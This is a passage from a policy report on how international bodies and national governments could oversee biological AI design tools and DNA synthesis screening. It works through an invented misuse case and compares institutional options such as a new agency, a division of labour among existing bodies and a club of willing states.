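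Research funders could speed up the adoption of managed access. The American government made screening compulsory for its grant-holders without legislation from Congress, and it could likewise require those who build a level 3 or level 4 AI model to put it behind managed access. Carter and Butchello want funders and governments to create incentives of this kind as platforms develop and developers gain experience. A funder that also paid for hosting would remove a small laboratory's most reasonable objection, which is the cost.

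## Dividing the work among existing bodies or creating a new one

Suppose a Canadian company trains a model that designs virus genomes and publishes its weights. A group in Brazil downloads the model, trains it further on data the company had left out, and then orders DNA from a supplier in Malaysia. The software used by the supplier finds no close match to a known pathogen, but the supplier's staff can't find any trace of the institute named on the order.

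In this invented case, none of the three countries has a law on biological AI tools or DNA screening. All three belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and WHO, but only Canada belongs to the Australia Group and the network of AI institutes. The last row below covers an outbreak that follows if nobody stops the order.

| Step | Who has authority | Who can only advise | What no international body does |
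|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the weights | Canada, if it passes a law; the European Commission, if the company offers the model in Europe and it counts as general-purpose | The AI institutes, WHO, the UN's AI panel, NTI | Require a test before every release |
| The group adapts the model | Brazil, most clearly if the purpose is hostile | The same bodies, if they hear of it | Notice the download or test the new version |
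| The supplier receives the order | Malaysia; the supplier, which can refuse | IBBIS, the industry consortium, ISO | Make the supplier screen, or warn Brazil and Canada |
| People in Brazil fall ill | Brazil, which must notify WHO; the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, if someone alleges an attack | WHO, which needs Brazil's consent to send a team | Search the group's computers without Brazil's help |

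Until people fall ill, national governments hold nearly all the authority, and each sees only part of what is happening. Canada can find out what the company built, Brazil can visit the group, and Malaysia can learn that somebody placed a strange order. On its own, the order might seem to come from a careless start-up. The supplier would find it alarming if it knew that the customer had just retrained a powerful virus model, but nobody is responsible for connecting the two facts.

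The next table shows each possible host's role in the six oversight functions. A dash means the host has no real role.

| Host | Scientific assessment | Rule-setting | Model testing | Access control | Compliance checking | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | If members create the science mechanism | By consensus | – | – | – | Consultation |
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | – | – | – | – | – | Alleged attacks |
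| OPCW | Toxins | Toxins | – | – | Toxins | Toxins |
| WHO | Advice | Mostly guidance | – | Pathogen data, if the annex allows it | – | Outbreaks, with consent |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Effects on nature | Data payments, modified organisms | – | – | – | – |
| Security Council and 1540 Committee | – | Binding, barring a veto | – | – | Reports on national laws | Binding, barring a veto |
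| Australia Group | – | Export lists | – | Licences for unpublished models | – | – |
| Network of AI institutes | Some | – | Mostly language models so far | – | – | – |
| European Commission | – | General-purpose models | General-purpose models | General-purpose models | General-purpose models | – |
| UN AI panel | Non-military uses | – | – | – | – | – |
| Non-governmental bodies and DNA suppliers | Risk index, surveys | Voluntary standards | Methods only | Hosted tools, DNA orders | – | Order records |

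Eight of the 11 hosts can set some kind of rule, but only two can test a model. Of those two, only the European Commission can also fine the developer, and most biological AI tools fall outside the law it enforces. Another set of principles would therefore add little. Governments most need someone to test the tools and a way to act on the results.

### One lead host with a wider mandate

Governments could give the whole job to one existing body. The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest match by subject, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more staff and experience. Either would need a wider mandate, and some legal routes to widening it are much faster than others.

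| Route | Legal steps | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| A shared understanding of the Biological Weapons Convention | No member at a Review Conference objects | 2027, or else 2032 |
| An amendment to the Biological Weapons Convention | A majority of members (96 of 190) accept it | Mid-2030s or later |
| An amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention | At least 97 votes for and none against, then ratification by every state that voted for it | Probably as long |
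| A new WHO treaty | Two-thirds of the Assembly adopt it, then enough states ratify it | About seven years |
| A Security Council resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Months |

Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets any member propose an amendment. Once a majority have accepted it, the amendment binds those members, and it binds any other member only if that member accepts it too. If Canada didn't accept a rule on testing models before release, a Canadian company could ignore it.

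Article XI doesn't explain how members should negotiate the text of an amendment. They would probably negotiate by consensus at a conference, where one government could delay agreement on the wording even though the treaty gives nobody a veto over amendments. Members have never amended the Convention. In 1996 Iran proposed adding "use" to the ban in Article I, but most members thought the treaty already covered use, and the proposal failed.

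If the 2027 Review Conference started talks on AI and the 2032 conference approved an amendment, many governments would then need their parliaments' consent to accept it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to come into force, which took almost four years. An amendment that needs 96 acceptances could easily take until 2036.

WHO's recent record is not much better. In December 2021, its members decided to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, which is unlikely to come into force before 2029. news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports nine rounds of talks on the pathogen-sharing annex since July 2025, with more planned for January, February and March.

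Autonomous weapons are a closer comparison, because they also involve software that armies want. After more than ten years of discussion, states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument, but they did not agree on whether it would be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. The forum works by consensus, so even that majority was not enough.

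The Security Council can move much faster. It adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after President George W. Bush proposed it. But either the United States or China could veto a resolution on AI models, and even if it passed, the Council would still have to find somebody to test the models.

The main argument for a lead host is accountability. When responsibility is divided, each official can easily assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. With a lead host, the Malaysian supplier would know whom to call, and governments could hold the host responsible if nobody answered. Specialists could also build up experience in one place over many years.

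No existing body has both the mandate and the staff to oversee biological AI tools. The Biological Weapons Convention covers viruses but has almost no staff, and the OPCW, which has the staff, has no authority over viruses. A new AI programme under the Convention would also inherit the dispute over refused exports, and one at WHO would start without the United States. Waiting until 2036 to settle these problems would be too slow, because developers replace their models within a year or two.

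### Moving the work to the Geneva Protocol

Some delegates at the August 2026 talks in Geneva wondered privately whether a different forum might work better, though CBW Events notes that they spoke for themselves, not their delegations. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925. He thinks it would be an obvious choice if the Working Group fails, because investigations of alleged attacks and scientific advice to support them would fit within its ban on using biological weapons.

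The Protocol also has no article on peaceful cooperation, so negotiators could work on a science mechanism without balancing it against a cooperation mechanism. France, which keeps the treaty's official records, hosted a conference of member and non-member states in 1989, so there is a precedent for bringing them together.

But the Protocol has no secretariat, regular meetings or budget, and many developing countries would object to losing the link with cooperation. It would also be a weak basis for overseeing biological AI tools, because it applies when somebody uses a weapon in war, while the most useful time to examine a model is before its release. Moving the work there could improve investigations of an attack, but it would not affect the Canadian company's decision to publish.

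### A division of labour

Governments could instead leave each body's mandate unchanged and agree on which body does what. The bodies would need a common list of risky tools, a rule for acting on test results and a reliable way to pass on warnings. In our invented case, they could divide the work as follows.

RAND's Observatory, or a similar public list, would flag the Canadian model for examination. Canada's AI institute would test it before release, and a second institute, perhaps the British one, would check the result. The UN's AI panel would assess genome models as a class, so that countries without their own institute could rely on its assessments. The panel would leave questions about weapons programmes to the proposed science mechanism under the Biological Weapons Convention, and questions about toxins to the OPCW.

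Canada would then have to act on the result. Its government could make managed access a condition of research grants, or pass a law that covers private companies too. If the model scored badly, the company would keep it on a server and check users, and the Brazilian group would have to explain its project to get an account. The Malaysian supplier would screen the order as a second barrier. Export officials could support the scheme with a general licence for developers who check their users.

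If the group got hold of a model anyway and people fell ill, WHO would help Brazil deal with the outbreak, and Brazilian police would investigate the group. If a government presented evidence of an attack, the Secretary-General's Mechanism would take over the international inquiry, and the OPCW would help if the agent proved to be a toxin.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that bodies such as the OPCW and the UN BioRisk Working Group could develop common tests for AI models and share information about risks. The OPCW is a sensible place to share information about toxins, but the AI institutes are better placed to design the tests, because they already employ people who design such tests and the OPCW is still looking for AI staff.

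#### Passing on a warning

The people involved would need to exchange three kinds of information, and each should reach as few people as possible.

- **Test results.** The two institutes would keep the questions and detailed answers. The company, its government and any platform that hosts the model would receive a risk level and the conditions for access.
- **Suspicious customers.** The supplier would report the order to the Malaysian police, who would alert the Brazilian police through INTERPOL, the international police organisation.
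- **Outbreaks.** Brazil would notify WHO as it already must. If doctors suspected an engineered agent, a named technical contact in each government could ask developers and DNA suppliers for relevant records.

INTERPOL already links police forces in 196 countries, including all three in our case, so nobody would have to build a new network. It could pass on a warning about a private group. But its constitution bars it from political or military matters, so a suspicion about a government's weapons programme would have to go through diplomats or the UN.

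A deadline for police to pass on a DNA supplier's report would help. It could be 24 hours, the same time countries already have to notify WHO of a serious outbreak once they have assessed it. Many reports would concern honest customers with bad paperwork, so police should ask questions before accusing anyone, and delete the customer's name if the explanation is confirmed.

#### Settling disagreements

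Some disagreements are easy to foresee. WHO might want a laboratory to publish a new virus sequence while a security agency wants to restrict it. Two institutes might score the same model differently. The OPCW and the Secretary-General's investigators might both want samples from the same patients.

Nobody has authority over all these bodies, but the UN Secretary-General is in the best position to bring them together. He could convene a small committee from WHO, the OPCW, UNODA and the AI institutes, and governments could agree on some default rules in advance. During an outbreak, for example, sharing a sequence would take priority unless the committee decided otherwise within two days. If two institutes disagreed, a third would repeat the test, and the model would stay under the stricter conditions until that test was finished.

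Specialists from the OPCW and WHO have worked together before, under a single leader on the UN's 2013 mission to Syria. But that was one investigation of a past attack, and coordinating routine decisions about models would be different work. The committee also couldn't order Canada to delay a release or make Malaysia pass on a warning.

A great advantage of dividing the work among existing bodies is that governments could start in 2027. The work would go to people who already know their subjects, and a dispute in one forum needn't stop work in the others. If the Biological Weapons Convention's talks fail in December, for example, Canada and Britain can still test a model.

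Patrick and Barton describe what already exists as a "regime complex", a messy collection of overlapping treaties, organisations and networks. Dividing the work among existing bodies could be messy too. Coordinating them wouldn't create authority that none of them has. If Canada passes no law and attaches no conditions to its grants, the company can ignore a bad score. Each body also leaves out some countries. China belongs to neither the Australia Group nor the AI network, the United States has left WHO, and Brazil and Malaysia would depend on tests they had no part in designing.

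### The tabletop exercise in Munich

In February 2025, 14 outside experts and senior leaders faced much the same choice in a tabletop exercise that NTI ran at the Munich Security Conference. NTI's report on the exercise, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, December 2025), describes a fictional pandemic caused by a virus that an extremist group, posing as a biotechnology start-up, had engineered with AI tools. The participants received news of the outbreak in three stages. In the last stage, they acted as an international commission and recommended ways to prevent a repeat.

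They agreed that bodies such as the Biological Weapons Convention and WHO lacked the expertise and flexibility to deal with AI-enabled threats. Yet they were reluctant to create new regimes and preferred specific improvements to existing ones. They also wanted an official international forum to analyse threats and discuss "red lines", meaning capability levels that should trigger immediate action.

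The participants rated several ways to prevent misuse of biological design tools:

| Measure | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Managed access | The most promising, moderately to highly effective and feasible |
| Incentives, such as conditions on grants | Broad support, especially for use by national governments |
| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high effectiveness, medium feasibility |
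| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but some feared "security theater" |
| Penalties | Sharp disagreement, with doubts about international enforcement |
| Controls on training data | The least support, and most would reject them or explore them only narrowly |

These views fit a division of labour in which national governments and funders require managed access. The participants doubted that anyone could restrict training data already in public databases, but they hardly discussed data that scientists have yet to produce. The exercise therefore didn't really test the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which apply only to new data.

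Fourteen people are also too few to represent governments or scientists generally. The participants included two people from Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, and experts from Tsinghua University and the German army's microbiology institute, but nobody from WHO, the OPCW or the Biological Weapons Convention's office. The organisers wrote a story in which AI had helped cause 60 million deaths, so it would have been odd for the participants to recommend doing nothing. The recommendations are the report's own and don't necessarily reflect the participants' views. One is to build support for NTI's AIxBio Global Forum.

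The participants wanted the new forum to be official, but they didn't want a new regime or more work for the existing ones. They left open which government or organisation would host it, pay for it and decide who could attend.

### Kazakhstan's proposed agency

The oldest proposal for a new body under discussion in Geneva comes from Kazakhstan. In September 2020, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev suggested an International Agency for Biological Safety. An early paper in the United Nations archive describes it as a specialised agency that would be guided by the Biological Weapons Convention and accountable to the Security Council.

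Several states disliked the agency's proposed link with the UN Security Council, whose permanent members could have used their vetoes to control it. Kazakhstan's *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024) therefore revises the plan and renames the agency. The agency would report to the Council only when appropriate. It would take over the Biological Weapons Convention's declarations, along with the money and staff for them, and would host the proposed mechanisms for science and cooperation. It could also organise emergency help for a country after a biological attack, without waiting for the Council to decide.

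Kazakhstan proposes creating the agency first and giving it inspection powers later, once states agree on them. The precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed for 11 years when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it the task of checking that the treaty's members without nuclear weapons didn't build them. This phased approach is the best part of the proposal, because it is easier to extend the powers of an organisation that has offices, staff and a budget than to negotiate everything at once.

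In November 2024 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a Kazakh-led resolution without a vote. The resolution encouraged the Working Group to consider "the possibility of an international agency for biological security" among other arrangements. The EU replied that it was too early to endorse a single solution. The United States said it envisioned a self-governing organisation distinct from the existing health bodies. Singapore wanted a technical agency with operational independence.

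The Trench's *Biological weapons* (2025), a commentary on the first five years of Kazakhstan's proposal for an agency, argues that members have chosen to negotiate separate mechanisms now, which they might combine into an organisation later. That process would probably continue beyond the 2032 Review Conference. Kazakhstan's draft statute already has 24 articles, and the commentary warns that this much detail could make the plan harder to negotiate. It suggests that Kazakhstan turn the agency into a testbed, for which outside researchers would write technical studies without asking governments to take a position.

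Kazakhstan has kept campaigning for the agency. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and Russia Hold Interagency Consultations on Biological Security* (2026) reports that officials discussed promoting it at talks in Moscow in May. Kazakhstan's foreign minister raised it at the UN in September, according to Qazinform's *Tileuberdi presents Kazakhstan's security, environmental and water Initiatives at UNGA General Debate* (2026). Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Казахстан выступил за создание международного агентства по биобезопасности* (2026) reports that in November a Kazakh minister called for more active work on it. Russian interest could help win over one of the delegations that have objected in Geneva, though it may make some Western governments more suspicious.

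Kazakhstan's proposed agency would give the Biological Weapons Convention the permanent staff it lacks. Kazakhstan also argues that a single structure would save money, but its paper includes no estimate of the cost. The benefit for biological AI tools would be indirect. The paper mentions AI only as one of several developments that make verification harder, and it gives the agency no authority over developers. If the agency existed, it might host a better scientific discussion of the Canadian model, but it couldn't test the model or delay its release.

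### An agency modelled on civil aviation

NTI looked at aviation when designing its AIxBio Global Forum. NTI's 2024 white paper compares seven organisations and finds that five don't set standards: the Global Partnership on AI, the Partnership on AI, CEPI, the World Institute for Nuclear Security and the World Economic Forum. IBBIS works on standards but lacks official ties to the UN. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states, but it takes about two years on average to produce a standard.

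The white paper considers three long-term forms for the Forum. It could join a UN agency or another official standard-setting body, which would give it authority but slow it down. It could remain independent, which would keep it quick but limit its influence on governments. Or it could join an initiative such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that already brings companies and researchers together but has no UN status and didn't focus on biology. NTI thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI and that independence was more feasible for the foreseeable future.

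The comparison is more useful for choosing a forum than for choosing an overseer. The seven organisations don't include the OPCW or the nuclear agency, and none of them inspects companies for weapons work. NTI gives only a line or two of advantages and drawbacks for each organisation. NTI also helped create IBBIS, one of the two models it recommends for the short term.

ICAO's way of sharing power is worth copying. All members can attend its assembly. A smaller elected council, which includes the states most important to air transport, makes decisions between sessions. Independent experts do the technical work, while companies and governments observe. A biological AI agency could similarly reserve some seats for countries with many developers and others for countries that mostly bear the risk.

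The way aviation rules take effect would be harder to copy. ICAO sets standards and audits governments, which license their own airlines and aircraft. Countries have to recognise one another's certificates only if they meet the minimum standards, so an airline from a poorly regulated country can lose the right to land abroad. This gives its government a strong reason to improve its regulation.

An aviation-style agency would have more control over a Malaysian DNA supplier than over a Canadian developer of an open-weight model. Countries can bar airlines from states with poor safety oversight, but if Canada certified the developer badly, Brazil couldn't stop people from downloading the model. The approach would work better for hosted services, which other countries could block. It would work best for DNA, which is shipped across borders, because governments could let laboratories buy only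 from suppliers in countries that pass an audit.

### An agency modelled on nuclear safeguards

The nuclear agency is one of the most common models in proposals for overseeing AI, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The paper also warns about slow diplomacy and about companies gaining too much influence over a new regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that many scholars think it would be wrong to copy any single institution.

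*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements to find lessons for AI agreements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. For each, it examines the purpose, main powers, decision-making and at least one case of suspected cheating.

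Their main conclusion is that verification is essential. They contrast the nuclear and chemical agreements, which provide for inspections, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no means of detecting the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, though it employed more than 50,000 people. They find that requiring consensus can lead to gridlock, as it has in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that agreements between two countries can collapse when relations worsen. Russia suspended its participation in the last START treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

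Inspectors seem to be better at checking a tip than at finding a well-hidden programme. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, even though the nuclear agency had inspectors, and inspections then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. A body that oversaw biological AI tools would need a safe way for employees to report what their laboratory was doing, and staff to investigate the reports.

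Five cases chosen for their relevance can't show which features make an agreement succeed. All five concern governments' weapons or exports, and the comparison is about advanced AI in general rather than biological tools in particular. Unlike a uranium enrichment plant, a university protein model is cheap, easy to copy and useful to thousands of people, and these differences matter for inspection.

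Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully, which gives them a reason to join and stay. A biological AI agency could create a similar incentive by offering laboratories in poorer countries, such as Brazil and Malaysia, free computing time and access to hosted models if their governments adopted its safety rules.

The strongest argument for such an agency is that it could have powers nobody has now. It could employ its own testers, require members to regulate developers and send inspectors to hosted services. But governments would have to agree to all of that, and the United States opposes international regulation of AI. The nuclear agency opened less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, but the treaty that made inspections compulsory for most of its members came into force only in 1970. A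 biological agency on that schedule would get its main powers in the 2040s, and even then it couldn't recall an open-weight model.

### A club of willing states

A new body would be quickest to set up if it had few members. NTI's white paper suggests a "coalition of the willing" that gradually attracts more countries, and Patrick and Barton similarly favour closer cooperation among like-minded governments. A few countries with leading developers could agree to test the riskiest biological models before release, accept one another's test results and require managed access for models that score badly. They could do this through a political agreement and write the rules into their own laws and grant conditions, without waiting for a treaty.

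Scientists have already suggested a starting agenda. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a joint statement from the International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in London in April 2026. The statement called on states to recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat, introduce tiered oversight and coordinate DNA screening.

Participants in NTI's exercise recommended looking to banking for ideas. One successful club there is the Financial Action Task Force, which seven large economies and a few partners set up in 1989 and which writes rules against money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of doing business with places it publicly lists as falling short. A biological AI club could use access to research grants, hosted models and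 the DNA market as a similar incentive to follow its standards.

The club's rules would probably have changed the first step of our case. Canada would have tested the model, and the company might have kept it on a server. The Brazilian group could still have looked for an open-weight model from a country outside the club, and the Malaysian supplier would have had no new duty. A club without China would also leave out many DNA suppliers and developers of biological tools.

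A new club of countries would face the same complaints of unfairness from the start that importing countries make about the Australia Group, especially if the club's members were mostly rich and refused access to scientists elsewhere. Its founders could avoid much of this by publishing the conditions for membership and admitting any country that met them, without a vote. Countries such as Brazil and Malaysia could then join by testing risky models and screening DNA orders, and would have a say in the next set of rules.
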